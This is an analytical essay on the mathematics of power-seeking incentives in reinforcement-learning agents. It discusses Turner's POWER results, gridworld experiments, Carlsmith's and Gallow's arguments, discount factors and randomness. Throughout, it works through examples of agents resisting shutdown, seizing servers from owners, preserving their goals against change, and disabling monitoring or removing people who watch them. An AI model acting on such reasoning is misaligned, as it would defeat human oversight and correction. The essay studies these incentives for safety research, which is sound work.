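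At γ = 1, the agent maximises its long-run average reward, which a one-off loss of reward doesn't affect. The share of goals for which accepting the loss is better is n/(n+1), whether the loss is 1/2 or a million.

The early paper applies this limit to a standard textbook grid of eleven cells, where the agent can stay in any cell forever. If one cell represents shutdown, sufficiently farsighted agents avoid it under 10/11 of reward functions, which is n/(n+1) with n = 10. Turner and colleagues add that if the agent will be forced into that cell unless it acts, 10/11 of farsighted agents will prevent this, "no matter how complex the preventative action".

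That is correct only if we fix the preventive action first and then let γ approach 1. Suppose prevention reduces the agent's reward by 100, the equivalent of a hundred steps at the highest possible reward. In the investment example with ten extra outcomes, prevention is then worthwhile for no goal at γ = 0.99, for 81 per cent of goals at γ = 0.999, and for 90 per cent at γ = 0.9999. For any discount factor below 1, no goal would make prevention worthwhile if it lost the agent enough reward.

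The limit is also a poor guide to how far an agent would go to avoid being shut down. An average-optimal agent is indifferent between a precaution that gives up a little reward and one that gives up a great deal, provided that both work and leave it equally well off afterwards. Thorstad notes that shutdown avoidance would lead to catastrophe if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown. An agent that takes the lost reward into account, even a very patient one, would choose a method that gives up less if it had one.

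### More patience is not always more incentive

The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that for any one goal in a finite environment, there is a discount factor beyond which further patience no longer changes which policies are optimal. No single threshold below 1 works for every goal. In the investment example, if y exceeds x by 0.001, the agent should invest only when γ passes 0.998.

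An agent's preference can reverse more than once as γ rises toward that threshold. In one of the small fork environments in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the left branch is better at very low and very high discount factors, and the right branch is better in between. Turner and colleagues prove that the ranking of two courses of action can reverse at most 2N − 2 times, where N is the number of states.

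A power grab with lasting consequences can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to take over some servers, which bring it an extra 4 on the next step. The owners then notice and restrict the agent, so it loses 0.2 on every step after that. The agent should take the servers only if its γ is between about 0.25 and 0.94. Below that range, the benefit comes too late, and above it, the permanent restriction outweighs the brief gain. Patience therefore raises the incentive to acquire lasting power, but can lower it when other people will notice and punish the agent.

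### From infinite patience to any discount factor

The early paper related power-seeking to instrumental convergence only in the limits where the discount factor γ approaches 0 or 1. Its main results concerned agents with γ approaching 1, which Turner has informally described as infinitely farsighted. The paper acknowledged this restriction and left other discount factors to future work. For agents in between, we would have to find the share of reward functions that satisfy a complicated set of inequalities, which is hard even in small environments.

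The final version uses symmetry to avoid most of that calculation. As the fork with the corridor showed, Proposition 6.9 covers agents with ordinary patience, but only where the options match exactly. Theorem 6.13 allows a looser match but still applies only in the limit.

Symmetry shows which side has the majority but not how large the majority is. In the fork with the corridor, suppose all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Turning right, towards the hall and away from shutdown, is optimal for 50.2 per cent of goals at γ = 0.01, 61.7 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 66.6 per cent at γ = 0.9, and the share approaches two thirds as γ approaches 1. The theorem still holds for a very short-sighted robot, but using it to predict the robot's choice would be little better than tossing a coin.

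The early paper also proves that patience and instrumental convergence are closely connected, again in environments without randomness where rewards are independent draws from one distribution. If no reward function could make the agent choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, then no action is more likely than another to be optimal.

If an agent can reach every state from every other in one step, it has as much POWER in every state as any environment of that size allows. Agents seek power when they have to take intermediate steps to get what they want, but this agent can go directly to the best state and stay there.

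### Positions an agent can easily regain

Proposition 5.5 of the final paper gives the earlier limit on the gap in POWER between two states that can each reach the other in one step. Its general form limits the gap to (1−γ) times the range of rewards, provided that the moves in both directions are certain to succeed.

The proof is short. Call the better state s and the other one s′. An agent in s′ can go straight to s. At worst it receives the lowest possible reward, b, for one step, and from then on it has everything that s offers. In the per-step average the first step has a weight of 1−γ and the rest a weight of γ, so

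POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ) × b + γ × POWER(s)

The gap between the two is therefore at most (1−γ) × (POWER(s) − b), and POWER(s) cannot exceed the highest possible reward. Repeating the argument for states d steps apart limits the gap to (1 − γ^d) times the range. For ten steps, the limit is 0.65 times the range at γ = 0.9 but less than 0.1 times the range at γ = 0.99.

These are averages per step. In total value, an agent with any given goal loses at most one step's range of rewards by being in s′ instead of s, however patient it is. The loss from an irreversible move has no such limit. Locking the robot into one room when it could have chosen between two reduces its total value by an average of 1.5 at γ = 0.9, 16.5 at γ = 0.99 and 166.5 at γ = 0.999. A more patient agent therefore has more reason to avoid permanent losses, while its reason to hold on to an easily regained position becomes small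 relative to everything else at stake.

An agent that can rent a server whenever it needs one has little to gain from keeping an idle server, even if it plans years ahead. But it may have a strong reason to stop someone from permanently closing its account.

A pause can also give an agent less reason to resist than a permanent shutdown does. If a pause lasts ten steps and the agent is sure to resume with the same goal and the same opportunities, it loses at most ten times the difference between the highest and lowest reward it can get in one step. Resisting the pause is worthwhile only if the agent would lose less reward than that by resisting. A farsighted agent could therefore accept such pauses but still resist permanent shutdown, or a pause during which it expects its developers to change its goal.

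This depends on certainty and on there being only one agent. An agent cannot easily regain a position if the way back sometimes fails or if a rival can occupy it in the meantime.

### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo computed how POWER varies across simple gridworlds, in which an agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. They gave each cell a random reward between 0 and 1, found the optimal policy, and averaged the results over many such reward functions. On a three-by-three grid, the agent has more POWER in the centre than in a corner, because it can reach any cell from the centre within two steps but needs four to get from one corner to the opposite one.

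In a larger maze, the pattern depends on the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and all junctions have about the same amount. At γ = 0.99, it is highest in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. The far corner of the maze is at least ten steps from the first, but no cell is more than seven steps from the second. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both junctions, but a farsighted agent has more at the second. The researchers found the same shift on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

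A result in the early paper by Turner and colleagues helps explain this shift. If an agent has to walk along a corridor before it gets any choice, its POWER at the start is a weighted average of the POWER at the end and the average reward of a single state, where the weight on the POWER at the end is γ raised to the number of steps. For a corridor of ten steps that ends in the hall with two rooms, where POWER is 2/3, the POWER at the start is 0.50 at γ = 0.5, 0.56 at γ = 0.9 and 0.65 at γ = 0.99. Distant options therefore add more to an agent's POWER the more farsighted it is, from almost nothing at γ = 0.5 to nearly their full amount at γ = 0.99.

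Patience can also change which of two positions is more powerful. For example, one position may offer an immediate choice between two lasting outcomes, while another offers a choice among three after a one-step wait. The second position has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3.

Harris summarises the experiments as showing that instrumental value concentrates in fewer and fewer central states as the planning horizon grows. This is right about how the cells rank, but the maps can exaggerate the differences between them. Each map's colours run from its own lowest POWER to its highest, so a tiny difference can look as striking as a large one. All moves in these grids are reversible, so by Proposition 5.5 the POWER of neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For a very short-sighted agent, a dead end has a POWER of about 0.67, because the agent can stay or go back, and the corridor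 cell next to it has about 0.75. The farsighted agent prefers a smaller set of cells, but on average it has less to gain per step by moving to a neighbouring cell.

The absolute amount of POWER increases with the planning horizon in gridworlds where the agent can stay in any cell, because it can move to a good cell and remain there. Harris writes in a note on the maps that POWER always increases with the horizon, but the earlier example of an agent that has to return at once from a neighbouring state is a counterexample.

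Harris also suggests that if farsighted agents all value the same few central cells, they may compete for them. He adds that experiments with one agent cannot settle this.

In reply to a reader's question, Harris hypothesizes that an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would act in two phases. It would first accumulate POWER by moving to positions that would be equally useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins. It would then spend that POWER on paperclips, leaving itself fewer and fewer options until it has none. He proposes testing this by plotting an agent's POWER along its route.

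The investment example supports the idea of a turning point. A longer horizon makes more preparation worthwhile, so the first phase is brief or absent when the horizon is short. If resources grow by 5 per cent per step when the agent reinvests them, and it values them in proportion to their amount, waiting another step is better than spending whenever γ is above 0.952. An agent with γ above that threshold would put off the second phase for ever unless growth slowed or it had a deadline.

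### Time to gain power and time to use it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the planning horizon one of the conditions for an AI to "go rogue", by which he means seeking or keeping power in harmful ways that its developers did not intend. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that the AI has to care about consequences far enough ahead to have time to gain power and then use it for whatever it wants. If an AI has to finish a coding task in ten minutes, breaking into other computers for more processing power might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to do it.

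Suppose a task is due in ten minutes but needs another 15 minutes of computing on one machine, and a second machine would double the speed. If the agent takes one minute to get the second machine while the first keeps running, it finishes after eight minutes. If it takes six minutes, it finishes after ten and a half and misses the deadline. The second machine is therefore useful only if the agent can get it within five minutes. The deadline alone imposes this limit, without any discounting, so an agent with a discount factor γ close to 1 would make the same choice if it cared only about this task.

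As Carlsmith points out, the required horizon therefore depends on how quickly an AI can gain and use the power. He expects the most worrying forms of power-seeking, which aim at large amounts of resources, to require a fair amount of patience. He also thinks that many useful tasks are too short to encourage power-seeking on that scale, but that some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are long enough. An AI could also acquire a long horizon by accident, for example if it came to interpret "harmlessness" as minimising harm even in the distant future.

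Meeting the condition on horizons doesn't mean an AI will seek power. Carlsmith asks what the AI would gain if it succeeded, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be and how good its best alternative is. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. If she succeeded, she would have to spend her life on the run.

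A longer planning horizon affects these factors differently. In the earlier gamble, the present position was worth 0.6, success 0.8 and failure nothing. If the agent receives these amounts at every step forever, an attempt with an even chance of success yields an average of 0.4 per step, less than the 0.6 it already has. The agent should refuse at every discount factor, because a longer horizon increases the value of success, the value of the present position and the loss from failure by the same factor.

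If the chance of success is nine in ten, the attempt is worth 0.72 per step. A one-off penalty of 5 would then deter an agent whose effective horizon is shorter than about 43 steps, but not a more patient one. A longer horizon makes a one-off penalty matter less, but it doesn't improve bad odds. Some of what Carlsmith calls inhibitions may not be penalties of this kind. An agent that refuses to lie as a matter of principle would still refuse however long the benefits of lying lasted.

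### When power is quick and cheap

A short horizon does not always prevent power-seeking, though it is sometimes treated as a safeguard in itself. In the investment example, an agent with γ = 0.5 has an effective horizon of only two steps. If it has to give up only 0.01 for the extra option, instead of 1/2, the required lead falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the share of goals that justify the investment rises from 12.5 to 49 per cent. This is almost the same share as for an agent with γ = 0.99 that has to give up the full 1/2. Two steps are enough to satisfy Carlsmith's condition here because the agent gives up little and gains power on the next step.

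Delay has the opposite effect. If the same agent had to wait ten steps before it could use the new option, the most it could gain would be worth about 0.002 now, so it should refuse even the smaller sacrifice. The wait would barely affect an agent with γ = 0.99. At the original sacrifice of 1/2, the share of goals that justify making it would fall only from 49.5 to 49.4 per cent.

Short-sighted agents can also build up a lot of power in small stages. Suppose an agent can make five purchases, one per step, each costing 0.05. In one version, every purchase adds 0.1 to its reward on each later step. In another, the first four add nothing and the fifth adds 0.5. The total cost and the final position are the same. At γ = 0.5, each purchase in the first version is worth 0.1 when the agent makes it, so the agent makes all five. In the second version, the five purchases cost 0.097 in present value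 and bring in 0.031, so it makes none. An agent with γ = 0.9 would make all five in either version. A short horizon therefore prevents an agent from acquiring power when the benefit comes only at the end, but not when each stage is worth more to the agent than it costs.

Carlsmith mentions a stranger exception, in which an AI with a very short horizon might help another AI gain power because it suspects that it is in a simulation whose operator will soon reward it for helping. He does not regard such cases as central.

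Designers can also accidentally remove the protection of a short horizon by rewarding preparation directly. Turner and colleagues prove that the optimal policies for any reward function at one discount factor between 0 and 1 can be reproduced exactly at any other discount factor in that range by changing the reward function. A short-sighted agent can therefore act like a more patient one if it is rewarded immediately for reaching states that the patient agent would value.

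In the original five-state fork, "off" gave 0.6 per step and room A gave 0.9. The robot should go right at γ = 0.9 but left, to "off", at γ = 0.5. If the designer also gives it 0.72 for standing in the hall and 0.648 for standing at the fork, the robot with γ = 0.5 should go right and choose room A, as the robot with γ = 0.9 did. Designers often add rewards for progress because distant rewards are hard to learn from. If one of those rewards is for holding money, access or computing power, an agent that looks only two steps ahead may acquire them as readily as one that plans for years.

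## How randomness in the environment changes the incentive

In most of the examples so far, each action had only one possible result. Different kinds of randomness can strengthen or weaken an agent's incentive to seek power. Extra options, such as several ways of reaching a goal, are worth more if a chance event happens before the agent has to choose, but less if chance interferes with carrying out the choice. Random losses can justify a reserve of money or hardware, or make those resources less worth having, depending on what the agent uses them for. A constant risk of being stopped shortens the agent's planning horizon, unless gaining power would remove the risk.

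### Chance events the agent sees before it chooses

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short route worth 0.6 or a long one worth 0.5. If both are always open, the long route is useless to it. Now suppose each route is closed with probability 0.2, independently of the other, and the agent gets nothing if it sets out on a closed one. With only the short route, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it has both routes and can see which are open before it leaves, it takes the long one when only the long one is open. This happens with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the long route adds 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the expected value.

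If the agent has to choose a route before it can look, it picks the short one and expects 0.48, as before, so the long route adds nothing. Looking also adds nothing if the agent has only one route, because it can't avoid a closure. The agent gains the 0.08 only if it has both routes and can look before choosing.

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, generalize this connection by relating the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. If the agent in the example has only a forecast of whether the short route is open, and the forecast is right with probability q in either case, the long route adds 0.24q − 0.16. A perfect forecast gives the full 0.08, and one that is right 80% of the time gives 0.032. If q is two-thirds or less, the agent should ignore the forecast, and the long route again adds nothing.

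More randomness doesn't always make the long route more valuable. If each route is closed independently with probability p, the long one adds p(1 − p)/2. This rises to 0.125 at p = 1/2 and then falls, because the long route is then usually closed when it is needed. Its value also depends on whether the same events close both routes. If a storm always closes them together, the long one adds nothing. If they never close on the same day, it adds 0.10 when p = 0.2.

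The agent in this example has one fixed goal, but randomness still gives it a reason to hold options that it would otherwise never use. Similarly, the extra option in the trade-school example was no use to a student who wanted another career, but it would be of some use if careers could close without warning. If the agent makes the trip at every step, with new closures each time, a one-time loss of 1/2 for access to the long route is worthwhile when γ is above 0.86.

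Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, modeled a version of it for land that could be developed. In their model, development is irreversible, and the benefits of preserving the land are uncertain but become clearer with time. The prospect of learning more makes preservation more valuable, even to someone who is indifferent to risk.

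Suppose developing a piece of land is worth 0.55, and preserving it will turn out to be worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Someone who had to make a permanent choice today would develop the land, because 0.55 is more than the 0.5 they would expect from preserving it. Someone who could wait a year, learn what preservation is worth and then decide would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775, so waiting is better unless they discount a year's delay by more than about 29 per cent. The arithmetic is the same whether chance determines the value of preservation during the year or the value is already fixed and a survey will reveal it.

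### Waiting to acquire power

Option value is a reason to avoid irreversible losses, and shutdown is usually one of them. But buying resources can be irreversible too, and then option value favours waiting. Suppose a specialised server costs 0.4 and has an equal chance of being worth 1 or nothing, depending on which software people adopt next month. Buying it now gains 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average. Waiting, and buying only if the server proves useful, gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 on average.

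*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) studies this timing problem for an irreversible project whose benefits and cost both change at random. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options*, a paper on firms entering new markets, describes a fairly large body of empirical work consistent with the prediction that managers delay investment when uncertainty is higher.

The "duel" in that title is between the option to defer and the option to grow. An early entrant gives up the chance to wait but may gain opportunities that latecomers don't get. If buying the server now also secured an expansion worth 0.5 in the good case, buying now would be worth 0.35 and the agent should no longer wait. An unpredictable world therefore gives an agent more reason to keep the power it already has, but can either speed up or delay its efforts to acquire more. Money is fairly safe to acquire early, unlike a factory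 that makes one product, because the agent can still spend money on almost anything.

### Preferring a longer menu

Someone who books a table for next week may prefer a menu with fish and steak to a menu with either dish alone. If they already knew which dish they would want, a menu with only that dish would be just as good. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) shows that, given a further consistency condition, people with such preferences choose as if they had a list of possible future tastes and added up the value of the best item on the menu under each taste.

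POWER has the same mathematical form, with reward functions in place of tastes. If random events will determine which option best serves an agent's fixed goal, the agent is in much the same position as the diner.

Different lists of tastes can explain the same choices in Kreps's model, so the choices don't reveal what the person is preparing for. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) remove this ambiguity by expanding the set of things the person can choose between. They also allow a preference for commitment in some circumstances, as when a dieter prefers a menu without dessert. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014) extends the theory to repeated choices. In its model, a stronger preference for flexibility corresponds to more widely spread beliefs about future tastes. An agent that is nearly sure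 what it will want therefore has little use for extra options, even if the rest of the world is unpredictable.

### Choices that go wrong

Chance can also interfere after the agent has chosen. Suppose the agent chooses between two lasting outcomes with independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, and gets the other one by mistake with probability ε. The better outcome is worth 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3, so the choice is worth

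(1 − ε) × 2/3 + ε × 1/3 = 2/3 − ε/3

At ε = 1/2 this value is 1/2, the same as having no choice. If mistakes are more common than that and the agent knows it, it can choose the outcome it doesn't want and will usually get the one it does. The agent has less control when it can't predict the result of its choice, but a switch that always does the opposite of its label is predictable, so it gives as much control as one that works.

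Mistakes of this kind make it less worthwhile for an agent to gain more options. If it never makes such mistakes, an agent that has to decide before it learns its goal should give up 1/2 unit of reward to make the second outcome available when γ is above 0.75. This threshold rises to 0.86 at ε = 0.25 and 0.94 at ε = 0.4.

Random errors also give an agent a reason to acquire whatever prevents them. An agent whose choices go wrong one time in five would gain an average of 0.067 per step from making them reliable. It might do this by acquiring better tools, a faster connection, or control over whoever keeps interfering. Noise therefore lowers the agent's incentive to acquire further options if the agent cannot reduce it, but otherwise gives the agent an incentive to acquire the means of reducing it.

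A mistake does far less lasting harm if the agent can keep trying to undo it. The earlier limit on the gap in POWER between two neighbouring states assumed that moves between them always succeed. Suppose the move back to the better state succeeds with probability p at each attempt and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Repeating the proof with this change limits the gap to (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γp) times the range of rewards. At γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 0.01 if the move always works, about 0.02 if it works half the time, and 0.50 if it works one time in a hundred. A patient agent therefore loses little when the way back is somewhat unreliable, but can lose much more when it is very unreliable.

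### Empowerment

Empowerment, another formal measure of control, is defined so that noise counts as a loss. It comes from information theory, and Turner and colleagues compare it with POWER in an appendix. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. In other words, it measures how many bits of information the agent could send to its future self through its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about, so a choice between two outcomes gives 1 bit and a choice among eight gives 3.

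If an agent chooses between two outcomes and gets the wrong one with probability ε, its empowerment is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, a communication line that flips each bit with the same probability.

| Chance of a mistake, ε | Average worth of the choice | Gain over having no choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.133 | 0.53 bits |
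| 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.083 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |

The two measures match at the ends of the scale but differ in the middle. With one mistake in ten, the agent keeps four fifths of the gain from having a choice but only about half its empowerment. Variety that the agent doesn't control raises neither measure. For example, ten lamps that flicker at random give a room over a thousand possible appearances but don't increase the agent's power by either measure.

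Turner and colleagues have other objections to empowerment. The modeller has to choose the number of steps n, and no choice corresponds to a discount factor. In one of their examples, empowerment has one value for odd n and another for even n, so it has no long-run limit. In another, two positions have equal empowerment for every n, although the agent can choose an intermediate reward and a later reward independently from the first position but has to trade them off from the second. They accept that a version based on whole sequences of states might avoid these problems.

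### Reserves against random losses

People often save because their income might fall, which economists call precautionary saving. Agents in a risky world might accumulate resources for the same reason, but whether they do depends on how much an extra unit is worth to them when they have a lot and when they have a little.

Suppose an agent receives 10 units of computing time this month and expects 10 next month. It can carry unused units over and doesn't discount future value. If each extra unit used in a month adds less value than the one before, the agent should use 10 each month and carry over nothing. Now suppose next month's allowance is equally likely to be 5 or 15, so the average is still 10.

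If value is the logarithm of the units used, the agent should carry over about 1.1 units. An extra unit is worth 1/c to an agent already using c units, which is 0.2 in the bad month and 0.067 in the good one. The average, 0.133, is more than the 0.1 that the tenth unit is worth this month, so the agent gains by carrying some units over.

If value is instead c − c²/40, the agent still dislikes the risk, since it gets 7.5 from a certain 10 units and only 6.875, on average, from 5 or 15. But it should carry nothing over, because an extra unit is worth 0.75 in the bad month and 0.25 in the good one, which averages to the 0.5 it is worth this month. Disliking risk is therefore not enough to make saving worthwhile. The value of an extra unit must also fall quickly at first and then more slowly, so that a shortage raises it by more than an equal surplus lowers it. In 1990 the economist Miles Kimball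 named this property prudence. It requires the third derivative of the value function to be positive.

An agent that values units in proportion to their number has no precautionary motive. An extra unit is worth the same in every month, so the agent gains nothing by carrying units over, and if it discounts the future even slightly, it should use everything now. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could be like this if each unit of steel always makes the same number of paperclips. It might still acquire steel without limit, but it wouldn't be doing so as insurance.

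Dislike of risk can reduce power-seeking. Suppose an agent holds 100 units of a resource and can gamble them all on an even chance of 225 or nothing. If the agent values the resource in proportion to the amount it holds, it should accept, because the gamble yields 112.5 units on average. If it values the resource at the square root of the amount, it should refuse, because the gamble is worth 7.5 on average and the 100 units it already holds are worth 10.

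Value is not proportional to resources when a task needs a minimum amount of them. Suppose a job needs eight working servers and is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each server has a 0.1 probability of breaking down during the job.

| Servers held | Chance that at least eight work | Gain from the last server |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | – |
| 9 | 77% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.16 |
| 11 | 98% | 0.05 |

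Suppose an agent's job needs eight working servers. If servers never failed, a ninth would be useless. If each server has a 10% chance of failing, two or three spares are worth buying, depending on what a server costs, but a large stockpile is not. If the job could instead use any number of servers, with each working server adding 1 to the result, the same failures would make servers a slightly worse buy, because they would reduce the average worth of each server from 1 to 0.9.

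### A constant risk of being stopped

The hazard, h, is the probability at each step that something stops the agent or takes away what it holds. If h is constant and the agent gets nothing after being stopped, it receives a reward t steps away with probability (1 − h)^t. With a discount factor of γ, that reward has weight (γ(1 − h))^t, so the hazard has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − h).

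Even a patient agent has little reason to invest in gains it expects to lose soon. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.1, the combined factor is 0.891, and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about nine. In the earlier investment example, an agent accepts a one-time loss of 1/2 for the chance of a better lasting outcome. The share of goals that justify this falls from 49.5 to 44 per cent with a hazard of 0.1, and to 12 per cent with a hazard of 0.5. These results are the same if the agent is safe but may lose what it gained and return to its old reward.

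This assumes the agent can do nothing about the hazard. If it can remove the hazard, the same risk that discouraged other investments gives it a reason to make this one. Suppose the agent receives x per step while it runs and can remove the hazard completely by giving up 1/2 unit of reward once. At γ = 0.99, its rewards from the next step onward are worth 8.2x with the hazard and 99x without it. Removing the hazard is therefore worthwhile whenever x exceeds 0.0055, which is true for about 99 per cent of goals if x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

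That figure depends heavily on the assumption that a stopped agent gets a reward of 0. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so this assumption makes being stopped the worst possible outcome under every goal. If "off" instead has its own random reward, z, as it did in the fork, the agent should pay only when x exceeds z by 0.0055, which is true for about 49 per cent of goals.

| Discount factor γ | Share that should pay if being stopped is worth 0 | Share that should pay if it has its own random reward |
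|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 49% |

Which assumption is better depends on the goal. Giving "off" a reward of zero suits the chess robot, which wins no games when it is off. It doesn't suit an agent whose goal is for a bridge to stay standing, because the bridge may be just as likely to stand without the agent. The choice of assumption matters less when the agent has more options while running. If it can pick the better of two outcomes for as long as it runs, 66 per cent of goals justify giving something up for safety, even when "off" has its own random reward. With ten outcomes, 90 per cent do. Counting the options would suggest nearly the same shares, two thirds and ten elevenths.

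Power can also increase the hazard. Suppose an agent could raise its reward from 0.6 to 0.8 per step by stealing resources, at the risk that someone notices and stops it for good, leaving it with nothing. At γ = 0.9, the theft stops being worthwhile once the extra hazard exceeds about 3.2 per cent per step. At γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.33 per cent, because a more patient agent puts more weight on the future reward it would lose. An agent might want to remove sources of hazard, including rivals and people who watch for misbehaviour. Monitoring deters an agent that can't escape it, but if an agent can disable the monitoring, it has a reason to try.

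### Random goals and uncertain results

The calculations so far concern particular situations. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks whether anything general follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a value independently of the others, and no outcome is favored in advance.

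In a one-off decision between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever their consequences. With three or more, it matters how much each action leaves to chance. The expected value of an uncertain action is an average over several outcomes, and averages of independent numbers tend to lie near the middle. An action with a single certain outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards. Because Sia takes only the best action available, being very bad hurts an action's chances of being chosen no more than being mediocre would. Gallow proves that if the values follow a normal distribution, an action is more likely to be the best the less it leaves to chance.

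The exact measure is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for an even chance of two and 0.5 for an even chance of four. Suppose Sia chooses between one action with a certain outcome and two others that each give an even chance of two outcomes, and no two actions share an outcome. The certain action has a 37 per cent chance of being best, and each of the others has a 32 per cent chance. The bias is limited, because another of Gallow's results shows that in any choice among three actions that share no outcomes, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being best.

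This bias doesn't depend on patience. If all the outcomes in that example are permanent, discounting affects the three actions equally, so the percentages are the same at every γ. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines instrumental convergence as some actions being more likely than others to be optimal. It includes a proposition that, in worlds without randomness, convergence implies that these likelihoods change with γ, provided that rewards are independent draws from one distribution and options that are never uniquely best are excluded. With randomness, convergence no longer implies this. Randomness can make even an agent that looks only one step ahead somewhat predictable, but the agent then favours guaranteed outcomes, which may be dead ends.

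### Keeping choices open, at some risk

Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. In his example, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are five prizes and she has to take one, today's is the best with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. This calculation assumes a "sophisticated" agent, which predicts what it will choose later and works backwards. A "resolute" agent, which picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, is also likely to wait, because four of the five plans begin with waiting.

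The same mechanism favours preserving desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would guarantee that she picks the first. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever prize she now prefers. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, keeping them is better with probability 2/3, because it gives her the larger of two random values, and changing them gives her only one other.

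However, a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. She is more likely to play than to stay safe, because playing can lead to more decisions.

Like the hazard calculation, this verdict depends partly on how Sia values death. In a shorter version, a survivor of one round chooses between two new prizes, and all values are uniform between 0 and 1. If death has its own random value, playing is better for 64 per cent of goals. If death is worth 0, playing is still better for 56 per cent, because the choice between two prizes makes up for the risk. With death still worth 0, the share falls to 42 per cent if the survivor gets only one prize. So Gallow is right that extra choices can outweigh a threat to survival,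 but they do so more easily if death has a random value like any other outcome.

Extra options can also leave an agent worse off. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes longer to consider, and that having more options than others do may cause resentment and rivalry. In one of his examples, Sia gives up paperclips to avoid information. An infallible predictor has already given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back. If she learns the prediction first, she will have no reason to hand one back, so the predictor will have given her nothing. She can give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. If she is sophisticated and chooses whatever action would be the best news about her winnings, she does so, hands one back and ends up with 9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would end up with 99. Such predictors are unusual, but the example shows that the case for keeping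 options open depends on an agent being able to trust its future choices.

### Why Gallow finds no general drive for resources

Gallow finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving one's own mind. Sia may not know what she would do with a better mind, so improving it could leave more to chance. Keeping a new, disruptive agent running may make the future less predictable than switching it off. Even if a world without people were more predictable, a plan to get rid of them might depend heavily on how they responded. Other agents also tend to force decisions on Sia, so a future without them might contain fewer choices.

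A bias toward an action also doesn't make that action likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Thorstad adds that to threaten humanity, agents would have to be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humans, which is much more than a slight preference for keeping options open.

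The negative result depends on a strong assumption about what Sia can care about. Gallow argues that real decisions are "grand world" decisions, in which each outcome includes how it came about. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to collect computers, and we shouldn't rule this out. But he also assumes that the values of these detailed outcomes are independent. How much Sia values reaching a goal with borrowed money then has no bearing on how much she values reaching it without borrowing, so she has no general reason to want the means to her ends.

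Most goals we can describe do not assign each outcome an independent value. A system that wants a disease cured will value a cure about equally whichever laboratory finds it. If more computing power raises its chance of a cure from 0.5 to 0.9, it has a reason to want that power, which assuming independent values would obscure. Even on Gallow's own measure, resources that make success more reliable leave less to chance. An even chance of two outcomes scores 0.71, while a 0.9 chance of one of them scores 0.91.

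Gallow's argument shows that random desires and rational choice alone don't imply that agents will generally seek resources. That claim also needs assumptions about how an agent's goals are structured and what decisions it will face. Gallow assigns no probabilities to decisions because he knows of no natural way to do it, so he cannot say how often resources would help in practice.

### When randomness breaks the symmetry

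Turner and colleagues' symmetry argument also works in a random environment, as long as the probabilities match too. But they note that irregular randomness can make it hard to find the match required by Theorem 6.13, their main result about average reward.

In a modified fork, a robot can go to "off", which always works, or try to reach room A or room B. Each attempt to reach a room fails one time in ten and leaves the robot in a ditch permanently. Going to "off" gives a long-run pattern with all its weight on one state, while trying for a room gives a pattern with weight 0.9 on the room and 0.1 on the ditch. Relabelling the states can't turn one pattern into the other, so the theorem doesn't apply.

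More of the permuted goals can then favor shutdown than favor trying for a room. Suppose a reward function gives 1 in three of the five states, 0.95 in another and 0 in the last. Of the 20 ways to assign these rewards, going to "off" gives the higher average reward in nine, trying for a room does in seven, and four are ties. Impatience produced the same nine-to-seven split in the earlier five-state fork, but here a one in ten chance of a ditch produces it even though the robot is as patient as it can be.

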